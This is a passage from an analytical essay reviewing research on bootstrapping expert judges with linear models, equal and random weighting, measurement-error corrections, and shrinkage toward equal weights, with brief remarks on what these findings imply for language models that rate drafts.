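Simple subtraction gives a gain of 0.09 from consistency and 0.15 from better weights. The first figure understates the effect of inconsistency, because the model also discards the judge's non-linear knowledge. If we start from 0.79 instead, mismatched weights reduce accuracy to 0.64 (a factor of 0.81), and inconsistency reduces it further to 0.51 (a factor of 0.80). Knowledge outside the linear model then adds a little back. The remaining difference from 0.55 arises because a product of averages is not the average of the products. By this calculation, the two faults reduce accuracy about equally,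 each removing roughly a fifth of what was available.

Median matching was 0.91 and the mean was 0.81. In the typical task, people's weights worked nearly as well as the best ones, but a minority of tasks with very poor matching pulled the mean down. Many of those tasks had a lot of cues. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. It was highest, at 0.91, in tasks where every cue deserved the same weight. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that people start with simple expectations about how a task works, and that equal weights happen to fit those expectations.

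In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to identify or infer the cues themselves had a validity of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who received the cue values from the experimenter. This fits Dawes's view that people are better at finding and coding information than at combining it, but the two groups were doing different tasks. Judges who look for cues themselves may also pick up some that the researcher never recorded.

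Part of the increase from 0.64 to 0.79 is luck, because researchers usually compute R_e without cross-validation. Goldberg's clinics show how large this effect can be. The best weights had a validity of 0.46 when fitted to all 861 patients, and between 0.49 and 0.66 when fitted to each clinic separately. The highest figure came from the smallest clinic, which had 42 patients. The clinics may really have differed, but the standard correction for fitting 11 weights to 42 cases alone lowers 0.66 to about 0.48.

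The judge's own model suffers much less from this, because its weights come from the judgements and not from the outcomes. The luck therefore adds almost its full amount to the gap between the two models. It also makes matching look worse than it is. G·R_e is fixed by how well the judge's model correlated with the outcomes, so if R_e is too high, G must be too low. In laboratory tasks the experimenter typically decides how the cues relate to the outcome, and R_e is then close to right, but there is more reason to distrust the figures for field studies and working experts.

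Replacing expert judges with perfectly consistent linear models of themselves barely improves accuracy (the table gives 0.49 and 0.51, and Karelaia and Hogarth put the difference at 0.01 before rounding), while using the best weights appears to add another 0.23. Experts were no more erratic than novices, and were more consistent once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, though they were no better at matching and no more accurate overall. They stand out in the table for their C of 0.17. A model of an expert gains about 0.09 from perfect consistency but loses about 0.06 because it leaves out what the expert knows that a linear model can't capture. Some of the 0.23 is luck in the fitting, and 27 tasks are too few to show how much. Even if half of it were luck, weights would still be a much bigger problem for these experts than inconsistency.

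Bootstrapping is imitation learning in its simplest form. On average across all tasks, it raises validity from 0.55 to 0.64, and learning from outcomes could add at most another 0.15. For experts, nearly all of the possible gain comes from learning from outcomes. A language model may not get the full gain from imitation, because it usually draws its answer at random from a range of likely ones, which can restore some of the inconsistency that a regression removes.

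### Other attempts to replace judges with their models

The idea that a model might surpass the person it copies is older than Goldberg's paper. In 1961 Yntema and Torgerson taught people a rule for scoring shapes by size, form and colour, with 180 combinations in all. They deliberately chose a rule that was not a weighted sum, so a linear model could not represent it. Goldberg reports that by the end of training one person's judgements had a validity of 0.84, while a linear model of those judgements had a validity of 0.89.

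In 1971, Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen obtained one of the larger gains from replacing judges with models of their judgements. They gave 98 psychology graduate students ten facts about each of 110 students, including test scores, college grades and personality ratings, and asked them to predict first-year grades in graduate school. The judges' average validity was 0.33. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) puts the gain from using the models at 0.17, so the models reached about 0.50 and accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in grades as the judges did. When the study was repeated with 41 other students, the gain was only 0.06.

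Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 large corporations and asked them to predict which had gone bankrupt. He published the results in 1976 as "conflicting evidence", since 77 per cent of the officers did better than the regression models of their own judgements, as Dawes recounts. Goldberg reanalysed the data and found that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. A few companies with extreme values can pull a regression's weights away from those that suit the rest, whereas a loan officer can treat very high and extremely high values alike. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72 per cent of the models beat the officers. The average gain in validity was 0.03, compared with a validity of 0.51 for the officers' judgements.

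Goldberg's reanalysis restores the case for bootstrapping, but it also shows how much the result can depend on the person who prepares the cues. Bootstrapping these officers without checking the cue distributions would have made most of their predictions worse.

Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 52 such tasks from 35 studies, leaving out any in which judges received feedback. The average gain was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The margin of error for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so they may have gained nothing. Kaufmann and Wittmann say that the model beat the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their individual results, rounded to two decimals, show 35 wins for the model, 6 ties and 11 wins for the judge. Two of these results are hard to believe, because eight students in a study of interviews appear to gain 0.73 and 0.67 from bootstrapping. Removing them would lower the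 overall average by about 0.01.

The lack of a gain is easy to explain for some tasks. In a weather study, forecasters' predictions of temperature had a validity of 0.96, and a model of the forecasters could add nothing. In the Hodgkin's disease study, three pathologists' overall ratings of 193 biopsy slides had no correlation with how long the patients lived, and neither did models of those ratings. Bootstrapping removes error from a judgement, but these ratings contained no valid information for a model to preserve.

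Companies have also tried the method on their own managers' decisions. Armstrong cites three studies in which it improved production decisions. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's summary of his review of forecasting, the model was more accurate than the expert in eight tasks, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

### When the model does better than the judge

Subtracting the judge's validity from G·R_e gives the exact condition, which Goldberg worked out. The model wins if

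G·R_e·(1−R_s) > C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

The left side is what the judge loses by being inconsistent, and the right side is what the judge gains from knowledge that the linear model leaves out. If the cues predict the outcome perfectly, the right side is zero, so the model beats any judge who has some validity and some inconsistency. If the judge behaves exactly like a weighted sum, R_s is 1, both sides are zero, and the model and the judge are equally accurate.

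To do better than his model, a judge would need a C above 0.35 under Karelaia and Hogarth's averages for all tasks, but the average C was 0.05. In Goldberg's data, C would have needed to be above 0.13, and it was 0.08. For expert judges the threshold is about 0.23 and their average was 0.17, which explains why experts and their models perform almost equally well. An expert who knows slightly more than his colleagues, or is slightly more consistent, will do better than his model.

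Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined this kind of algebra with results from many studies and plausible assumptions about how the terms vary together. He concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore recommended it for tasks where outcome information is missing or vague, since one can apply it "blindly" and still be confident of an improvement. It is most useful for these tasks because anyone with good records of outcomes could fit the weights to them directly.

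The claim that these models improve judgement slightly has held up well, but the claim that they do so under almost any conditions has held up less well. The models lost to the experts in 11 of 52 tasks, which is too many to assume that a model will beat a particular expert, even if some of the losses were chance. Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions give some guidance on where to expect a gain. The models' advantage was largest where the outcome was predictable, the judge was inconsistent or had little experience, the cues were supplied ready-made, or the cues overlapped little. A newcomer who scores standard forms is therefore a good candidate for replacement by a model of himself, unlike a specialist who examines the patient.

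Without outcomes, it is also hard to know whom to model. Goldberg found no dependable sign that identified the psychologist with the best model. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Psychologists who agreed closely with the group average had models about as good as that average, while those who disagreed with it had either much better or much worse models. He advised modelling the average itself or the person closest to it.

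### Measurement error

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann objected in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) that earlier reviews had underestimated the accuracy of both judges and models, because many criteria are themselves unreliable. If a reading comprehension test would rank the same children somewhat differently a week later, even a perfect forecast of their ability will not correlate perfectly with their scores. Unreliability multiplies the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reviewer who knows the reliability can correct the correlation by dividing by that square root.

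Kaufmann and colleagues applied corrections of this kind to 49 tasks from 31 studies, all without feedback.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's validity | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Validity of the judge's own model | 0.46 | 0.62 |

They conclude that bootstrapping is far more successful than people had thought, with a gain of 0.23 instead of 0.07. But the 0.23 is the difference between the corrected model and the uncorrected judge. When both are corrected, the gain is 0.17.

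Even 0.17 is probably much too high. An unreliable criterion lowers the judge's correlation and the model's by the same factor, so correcting for it should widen the gap only slightly. With a reliability of 0.8, for instance, a gain of 0.07 becomes 0.08. Kaufmann and colleagues got the larger figure by correcting matching and predictability separately and then multiplying them, which corrects for the unreliable criterion twice. In medicine, this raises the model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.76 and the physicians' from 0.40 to 0.53. In business, where the criteria were objective facts such as bankruptcies and share prices and needed no correction, the judges were ahead of their models by 0.03 both before and after the correction procedure.

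Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for the unreliability of the judges, which is harder to defend because unreliability is a real defect in judgement. If a physician gives two different answers about the same patient, at least one is wrong, and the patient suffers from it. The purpose of bootstrapping is to remove this inconsistency.

In their reliability figures, professionals' two judgements of the same cases had an average correlation of 0.78 across fields, so about 78 per cent of the variation was repeatable and about 22 per cent was noise. But a consistency of 0.77 means that a linear model captures only 59 per cent of the variation. Although the comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of studies, it suggests that nearly half of the variation classed as inconsistency in the lens model comes from stable habits that a weighted sum can't express. The low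 average for C indicates that most of these habits add little to accuracy. A linear model of an expert omits them, whereas a neural network trained on enough examples of the expert's work could learn them.

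## Studies that keep the experts' cues and replace their weights

Lens model studies infer an expert's weights by regression. A simpler test takes the cues that experts have recorded and combines them differently. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn did this in his 1972 Hodgkin's disease study. The three pathologists' overall ratings of severity did not predict survival, and according to Dawes some of the correlations had the wrong sign. Their nine separate ratings of each slide did predict survival once Einhorn combined them by multiple regression.

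Dawes doesn't report how well the cues predicted survival time or mention cross-validation, which matters with so many cues. A regression on nine random variables would typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with the survival times of 193 patients, so only a correlation of about 0.3 or more would be clearly better than chance.

Inconsistency can't explain why the overall ratings failed, because Kaufmann and Wittmann found no gain from replacing the pathologists with linear models of themselves.

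The pathologists' weights must have been worse than imprecise. A weighted sum of cues will correlate positively with the outcome if every weight has the right sign, unless nearly all the weight falls on worthless cues. So the pathologists either relied on features that had no bearing on survival or misjudged the direction of some informative ones. Dawes uses the study to illustrate his view that experts are good at coding cues and bad at combining them. But he also holds that experts know whether each cue predicts a better or worse outcome, which these pathologists apparently did not.

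The pathologists may have been rating something other than survival time. Dawes says they rated the severity of the disease, and a slide can show severe disease without showing how many months the patient has left. Either way, a model trained to copy their overall ratings would have learned nothing about survival, while one trained on outcomes could have used their coding.

### Graduate admissions at Oregon

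Dawes's study of graduate admissions followed 111 students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated the students they felt able to judge, and the typical student received five ratings. The cues were GRE score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the undergraduate college, which Dawes coded from 1 to 6 using a published guide.

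The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ones. A regression on the three cues reached 0.38 when Dawes derived the weights from half the students and tested them on the rest. Equal weights reached 0.48. The best possible weights for these particular students would have reached 0.54.

The committee's figure is much less certain than the others. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.19 therefore runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which means the committee's judgement may have been worthless or as good as the equal weights. The figure is probably also too low, because the committee had chosen these students itself. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the study as having 111 judgements, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

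The comparison between equal weights and regression uses many more students. Half the sample is about 55 students, or 18 per cue. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights, so this sample was close to the minimum.

### Ten thousand sets of random weights

In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, argued that models of judges succeed because they keep the judge's sound principles and drop his random errors. A year later Dawes wrote "I was wrong". He had begun to wonder whether the judge's principles contributed anything, or whether any weights with the right signs would do as well, and he asked a research assistant to find out.

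The assistant scaled every cue so that higher values should predict higher outcomes. He then drew a random number from a normal distribution for each cue and used its absolute value as the weight. He made 10,000 models this way for each data set. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes reported them again in 1979. All the figures are validities, averaged over judges or random models where there are several.

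| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, cross-validated | Best weights for these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
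| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The first task in the table comes from Goldberg, and the grade predictions come from Wiggins and Kohen's study and its repetition. Dawes reports 80 Illinois judges and 90 students, slightly fewer than Kaufmann and Wittmann report. The Oregon judges predicted grades for the same 90 students as the Illinois judges, so the table has four independent sets of cases, not five. The ellipses come from Yntema and Torgerson, who taught people to score them.

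If the judges had known how much each cue mattered, models built on their weights should have beaten models with random weights. The two kinds of model differed by only 0.01 for the psychiatric patients and the Illinois judges, and random weights were clearly ahead in both tasks with judges from Oregon. In lens model terms, matching was about 0.72 for the Illinois judges, 0.74 for random weights and 0.87 for equal weights. Random weights gave at least as large a gain as the judges' weights in three of the five tasks, so most of the gain from replacing the judges with models must have come from consistency.

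Only the sizes of the weights in these models were random. Dawes and Corrigan set the signs beforehand, from general knowledge of what each cue meant. Someone who guessed the signs of ten cues by tossing a coin would get them all right about once in 1,024 attempts. The judges' models took their signs from the judges' ratings, and if those implied that a cue counted in the wrong direction, the model reproduced the mistake. This may partly explain why the random weights sometimes did better.

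Random weights are a poor choice in practice because the 10,000 sets include bad ones as well as good ones. Equal weights beat both the average random model and the judges' models in all five tasks, and the first result is mathematically guaranteed. Equal weights also beat cross-validated regression in three of the four tasks where Dawes reports it. For the Illinois grades, the regression had to estimate ten weights from at most 90 students.

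Equal weights did much worse than regression only on the psychiatric patients, at 0.34 against 0.46. But Goldberg's five-scale formula, whose weights are all plus or minus one, reached 0.44 on the same problem. It does better than the equal-weighted sum of 11 scores mainly because it leaves out six of them. Leaving out a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so it is technically a choice about weights, but it is also a choice about which cues to use.

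The ellipse task was the only one of the five in which the judges' models clearly beat random weights. The true value of an ellipse was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. The formula treats the three measurements alike, so equal weights are the natural choice for a weighted sum. The ellipse task was also the only one in which people saw the right answer after every trial, so they may well have learned something about the weights.

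Averages can hide a few outstanding judges, so Dawes checked the individual results. Five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists were more accurate than the equal-weighted model. No judge in the Illinois study was, and Dawes says the same held in the repetition at Oregon.

If a language model learned to rate drafts or applicants by copying judges like these, and applied their weights with perfect consistency, its average validity over the five tasks would be 0.48. Training on outcomes could raise this to at most 0.67 with a weighted sum of the same cues. Equal weights reach 0.60 without any outcome data. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement without reinforcement learning, by knowing whether each cue counts for or against and ignoring the judges' opinions about relative importance.

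### Changing the weights from one candidate to the next

Dawes and Corrigan held each set of random weights constant across all cases. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, also drew a new set for every case, to imitate a judge with no fixed policy.

Yu and Kuncel's data came from a consulting firm whose psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs. They keep the firm anonymous because the results "do not paint a positive picture". The candidates took tests, sat interviews, joined group discussions and worked through a sample of a manager's paperwork. A psychologist then rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership, communication and motivation, and combined these into an overall rating. The criterion was the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's job performance. Yu and Kuncel ran each random method 10,000 times,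 with weights between 0 and 0.5.

| Method | Financial company, 231 candidates | Food retailer 1980–88, 195 candidates | Food retailer 1989–99, 421 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, redrawn for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, held constant | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

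At the food retailer, the sum of the psychologists' seven ratings predicted performance far better than their overall judgement did. In the earlier sample, the sum accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance and the overall rating for less than 3 per cent. The same psychologists gave both, so their skill at observing candidates cannot explain the difference. At the financial company, the gain was a negligible 0.02.

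Random weights, kept the same across candidates, beat the psychologists in all 10,000 runs in both food retail samples and in 77 per cent of runs at the financial company. The best weights look better than equal ones partly because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates. The standard correction for fitting seven weights lowers the validities of the best weights to about 0.18, 0.36 and 0.27, and the first is no higher than the result for equal weights.

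Some of the psychologists' deficit may have causes other than how they combined the ratings. If the companies hired partly on the overall rating, its range would be more restricted than the ranges of the seven separate ratings, as with an admissions committee's ratings. Information from interviews and test profiles beyond the seven ratings may also have misled the psychologists.

Redrawing the weights for every candidate roughly halved the validity of random weighting. At the food retailer, validity fell to about the psychologists' level. Yu and Kuncel report that redrawn weights beat the psychologists in only 8 per cent of runs in the earlier sample, but also that both averaged 0.16 there. These figures are hard to reconcile, so one of them is probably wrong. Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency badly damages experts' accuracy, and that applying weights consistently matters more than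 which weights are used.

However, the redrawn weights are inconsistent in two ways, because both the relative importance of the dimensions and the overall generosity of the marking can change from candidate to candidate. Yu and Kuncel drew the seven weights separately and describe no step that makes them add up to the same total each time. A candidate rated 3 on every dimension would score 6.3 if the weights added up to 2.1, but 4.2 if they added up to 1.4. That difference comes entirely from more generous marking, because changing priorities cannot affect a candidate whose ratings are all equal.

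A rough calculation suggests that nearly all the loss in validity arises because the sets of weights have different totals, which makes some scores more generous than others. Suppose the ratings average 3.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and any two dimensions correlate 0.5. These figures are invented but typical of such ratings. Drawing new weights in the way Yu and Kuncel describe would then lower the validity of the sum by about 44 per cent, close to the loss they found. If each set of weights had the same total, the loss would be about 2 per cent.

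This fits Dawes and Corrigan's results. If many different sets of weights predict about equally well, switching between them should do little harm, as long as the scores stay comparable. A judge who gives slightly more weight to leadership on Monday and to communication on Thursday therefore loses very little accuracy. Accuracy can fall much more if a good mood raises the judge's scores on Monday and a bad mood lowers them on Thursday, because scores from the two days are then no longer comparable.

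We cannot tell from the experiment which of these faults the psychologists had. Between 23 and 30 of them worked on each sample, so a typical psychologist assessed about 8 to 14 candidates, too few for Yu and Kuncel to study anyone separately. Some psychologists were presumably stricter than others, which would lower the validity of the pooled ratings even if each psychologist was perfectly consistent, but it would probably affect the seven separate ratings too.

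The distinction matters when a language model rates several drafts in separate runs. Weighting clarity slightly more in one run than in another does little harm, but if the model scores two points more generously in one run, it may pick the wrong draft. Rating all the drafts together, or averaging several ratings of each, should help, and neither requires knowing which drafts succeeded.

### Who chooses the cues

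The 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows that the choice of cues can do much to determine a decision before anyone discusses weights. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on the policymakers' three dimensions: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The two risks were almost perfectly correlated because both depend largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates, while stopping power depends more on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore be better at stopping an attacker without being more dangerous in other ways. Hammond and Adelman found such a bullet, and it was less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the police had asked for.

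The researchers' proposed equal weights were less neutral than they sound, because two of the three dimensions measured almost the same thing. Equal weighting in effect counted safety twice and stopping power once. The policymakers had largely fixed this balance when they listed what mattered. They may have wanted it, but nobody had to argue for it openly.

Denver is also weak evidence about accuracy, because Dawes gives no figures on whether fewer people were hurt afterwards.

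Dawes and Corrigan concluded that "the whole trick" is to know which variables to look at and then add them up. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether experts know what to look at. Most of these studies cannot test whether they do, because the researchers supplied the cues. Goldberg's psychologists received every scale on the questionnaire, and the Illinois judges received ten facts that someone else had selected.

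Libby's study of bank loan officers is more informative, since the officers had asked for the five financial ratios they used. They judged which of 60 companies had gone bankrupt. Half had, so guessing would have been right about 30 times. The officers averaged 44.4 correct answers. One of the five ratios, assets divided by liabilities, was right 48 times when used alone, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. Dawes chose this ratio after the outcomes were known, so its score is biased upward. Still, the officers had asked for a very good cue, and on average they did worse by combining it with the others than they would have by using it alone.

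Useful cues do not always have to come from an expert. A physician once asked Dawes whether one of his improper models could predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes proposed subtracting a couple's rate of arguing from their rate of lovemaking. In data from 42 couples in Missouri, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated 0.40 with their ratings of marital happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. A later study in Texas found a correlation of 0.81, but its participants rated their happiness after weeks of counting. One decided on a divorce after seeing the tally, so the counting may have influenced the ratings.

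Goldberg's formula gained a lot by dropping scales that clinicians normally read, which is some evidence that experts' cues could be improved. Dawes calls the formula actuarial, which suggests that Goldberg picked its five scales by looking at diagnoses rather than by asking clinicians which ones they trusted.

Even the best weights left about 70 per cent of the variation in Oregon's faculty ratings unexplained. One dean, on learning that the formula's correlation was about 0.4 and the committee's about 0.2, wrote that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied by asking why anyone should expect the rest to be predictable, when the students were all bright and about 20 years old, chance plays a large part in careers, and early recognition brings better colleagues and more success. This is a fair answer to someone who assumes that a better method must exist, but the formula could also have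 predicted poorly because the department never recorded the facts that mattered most. Distinguishing these explanations would require building one formula from the experts' cues and another from cues chosen by novices or by a search through the full files, then testing both on the same new students. Neither Einhorn's study nor any of the five in Dawes and Corrigan's table made that comparison.

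## The mathematics of averages and weights

Part of the rules' success follows from how researchers score the comparison. Recht shows this with a short derivation that first groups people with the same recorded cues. A fixed rule must give everyone in a group the same prediction, because its data don't distinguish them.

Suppose the outcome y is 1 if a man breaks his parole and 0 if he doesn't, and a forecaster states a probability p. Let S(p, y) be the penalty for stating p when the outcome is y. If a fraction q of a group break their parole, the average penalty in that group is

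q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

The overall average is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of all cases. The forecast for one group does not affect the penalty in any other, so the forecaster can treat each group separately. The best p for a group depends only on q and the choice of penalty.

With squared error, the penalty is (p − y)², and the group's average works out as

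q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q) but can make (p − q)² zero by setting p equal to q. In Burgess's Joliet table, 30 of the 88 men with ten points broke their parole, so the best single forecast for them was 34 per cent. Its average penalty is 0.225, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

Nobody knows q in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the rate among earlier cases is a good estimate of it. A rule fitted to past rates therefore does best almost by definition. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because choosing the metric also determines the best procedure.

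The derivation assumes that the expert has only the recorded cues. In Meehl's broken-leg example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but a clinician who knows that he has just broken his leg will correctly put the chance near zero. Such rare facts do little to improve average accuracy. If Glotz has a broken leg on one Friday in a hundred, knowing about it reduces the squared error by 0.81 on that Friday, or about 0.008 per Friday over the hundred. If the clinician's other forecasts are randomly ten points above or below 90 per cent, this variation adds an average of 0.01 to the squared error on each of those Fridays, which more than cancels the gain.

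Recht thinks scoring by averages leaves out several things. Populations change faster than people update their rules, and some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Practitioners who defer to software may lose their own skill. A family doctor or a judge may also consider benefits that nobody scores, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average.

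The argument also does not explain why such small formulas beat trained people by so much. Nobody who has only these cues can do better than the true group rates, but an experienced parole officer might know those rates quite well. Burgess could not have looked up the rates either, because his 21 facts, even when each was reduced to favourable or unfavourable, defined more than two million possible groups, and he had only 3,000 men. Nearly all the groups were empty, so he filled them in by assuming that every favourable fact was worth one point. The behaviour of weighted sums explains why such a crude assumption works.

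### The flat maximum

Suppose two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y each give twice as much weight to a different cue. Their predictions have a covariance of (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, and each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, so the correlation between them is 4/5, or 0.80. Dawes gives this figure as an illustration.

If X + 2Y is the best weighted sum for predicting some outcome, its correlation of 0.80 with 2X + Y is the matching term of the lens model equation. The validity of 2X + Y is then 0.80 times that of the best sum, for example 0.40 instead of 0.50.

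Smaller mistakes in a weight reduce accuracy much less. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considers a single standardised cue whose best weight is 0.9. Using a different weight, a, increases the squared error by (0.9 − a)². A weight of 0.8 therefore adds error equal to 1 per cent of the variance in outcomes, and a weight of 0.85 adds a quarter of 1 per cent. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum because a graph of accuracy against the weight has a broad, level top.

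Wainer extended this to several uncorrelated cues whose true weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that giving every cue a weight of 0.5 would lose, on average, less than k/96 of the variance, where k is the number of cues. His integral leaves out a factor of two, so the correct figure is k/48. With three cues, the best weights would explain about 81 per cent of the variance on average and equal weights 75 per cent. The loss is still modest, but few outcomes in psychology are anywhere near that predictable. With four cues, the best weights would have to explain more than 100 per cent of the variance on average, which is impossible, so the theorem covers only a few uncorrelated cues.

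How flat the maximum is depends mostly on the correlations between the cues. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two cues, from which one can calculate the correlation between an equal-weight sum and the best sum:

| Ratio of the best weights | Cues correlate 0.5 | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
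| 2 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

When the cues are positively correlated, a candidate who scores high on one tends to score high on the other, so any sensible weighting ranks that candidate near the top. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated cues, almost any weighted sum gives the same predictions.

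### How accurate an equal-weight sum can be

The validity of an equal-weight sum follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose there are m standardised cues, and cue i has a correlation of r_i with the outcome. The covariance of their sum with the outcome is the total of these correlations, Σr_i. The variance of the sum is m, from the cues' own variances, plus m(m − 1)r̄ from the pairs of cues, where r̄ is the average correlation between two cues. So

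validity = Σr_i / √(m + m(m − 1)r̄)

For three cues that each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate 0.2 with one another, this gives 0.9/√4.2, or 0.44. Ten such cues reach 0.57. Adding more raises the validity towards 0.67 but never beyond it, because the cues partly repeat one another. If the cues correlate 0.5, ten of them reach only 0.40.

This explains part of the formulas' advantage over people. An expert who relies mainly on one of the three cues has a validity of about 0.3, even if he reads that cue perfectly. A clerk who adds all three reaches 0.44 without knowing their relative importance.

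Dawes used the formula to prove that equal weights must predict better than random weights do on average. Averaging thousands of random formulas gives every cue nearly the same weight, so the equal-weight sum is in effect their average. An average of several valid predictions is more valid than a typical one of them, unless they are all identical.

### Fitted weights and small samples

Equal weights can do better than fitted ones because regression also fits the accidents of the sample, while equal weights don't depend on the sample. Edward Cureton warned of this problem with regression in 1951, in a passage that *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) quotes.

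The three sets of cues below are invented examples. Each set has three cues, and every pair within a set has a correlation of 0.2. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many past cases a regression needs before its weights do better than equal weights. The estimate comes from a standard approximation for accuracy on new cases.

| Validities of the cues | Best weights | Validity with best weights | Validity with equal weights | Past cases needed |
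|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.44 | regression never wins |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.34, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.44 | about 55 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | fewer than 10 |

In the second row, the best weights differ by a factor of almost four, yet using them instead of equal weights adds only 0.03. A regression on 30 cases would probably lose more than that through errors in its weights. The break-even point is about 55 cases, or 18 per cue, which agrees with Dawes's estimate of 15 or 20.

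The break-even point also depends on how predictable the outcome is. If all the validities in the second row were half as large, it would rise to about 250 cases, or more than 80 per cue. This may be why Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, set a much stricter standard. They drew samples from large real and artificial data sets, derived several kinds of weights from each sample, and checked which predicted best in the full set. According to *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), they advised against using regression weights for prediction unless the error is very small by social science standards or there are more than 100 cases per cue.

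*Simpler Isn't Better*, which partly repeats their simulations, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. For a range of conditions it considers plausible in social science, it recommends keeping ordinary regression unless researchers already know a lot about how the cues and the outcome are related, which is rare. The invented examples show how both recommendations can be right for different data. Regression may need fewer than ten cases to catch up or may never do so, depending on how unequal the true weights are, which a researcher choosing a method usually doesn't know.

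Researchers can also compromise by fitting the weights and then pulling them part of the way towards some safe value, a method that statisticians call shrinkage. Richard Darlington worked out the simplest case in 1978, as de Rooij and colleagues recount. If b is a fitted weight, β is the true one and σ² is the variance of b's error, then multiplying b by a number s between 0 and 1 gives an expected squared error of

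s²σ² + (1 − s)²β²

The first term is the error due to chance, and the second is the error that shrinking introduces. The total is smallest at s = 1/(1 + σ²/β²), which is below 1, so some shrinkage always helps. For a cue with a validity of 0.3, the best s is about 0.66 with 23 cases and 0.91 with 103.

Ridge regression applies the same idea to several weights at once. It chooses weights w that minimise

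(squared prediction error) + θ × (squared distance between w and w_prior)

In the usual version, every element of w_prior is zero, and θ controls how strongly the weights move towards w_prior. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, point out that zero is a strange starting guess. Even before seeing any data, people expect the quality of a house to be related to the experience of its builders. They set w_prior to weights of equal size, with signs estimated from the data. A very large θ then produces an equal-weight formula, θ = 0 produces ordinary regression, and values in between produce a compromise.

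They tested this on 20 data sets from earlier research on decision-making. The task was to predict which of two options ranked higher after training on only 50 pairs, and they repeated it with 1,000 different splits of the data. Ordinary ridge regression did well overall but lost accuracy when the penalty was strong, while the version with the equal-weight prior stayed accurate at every penalty strength. This robustness disappeared when they used shuffled regression weights as the prior, so the benefit came from choosing a sensible prior, not just from shrinking the weights toward something other than zero.

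De Rooij and colleagues predicted symptoms of depression from nine coping styles, and also found that shrinking towards equal weights reduced prediction error. Their fitted formula still gave a negative weight to positive reappraisal (looking for the good side of an event). Data can therefore override a prior of this kind when they clearly contradict it.

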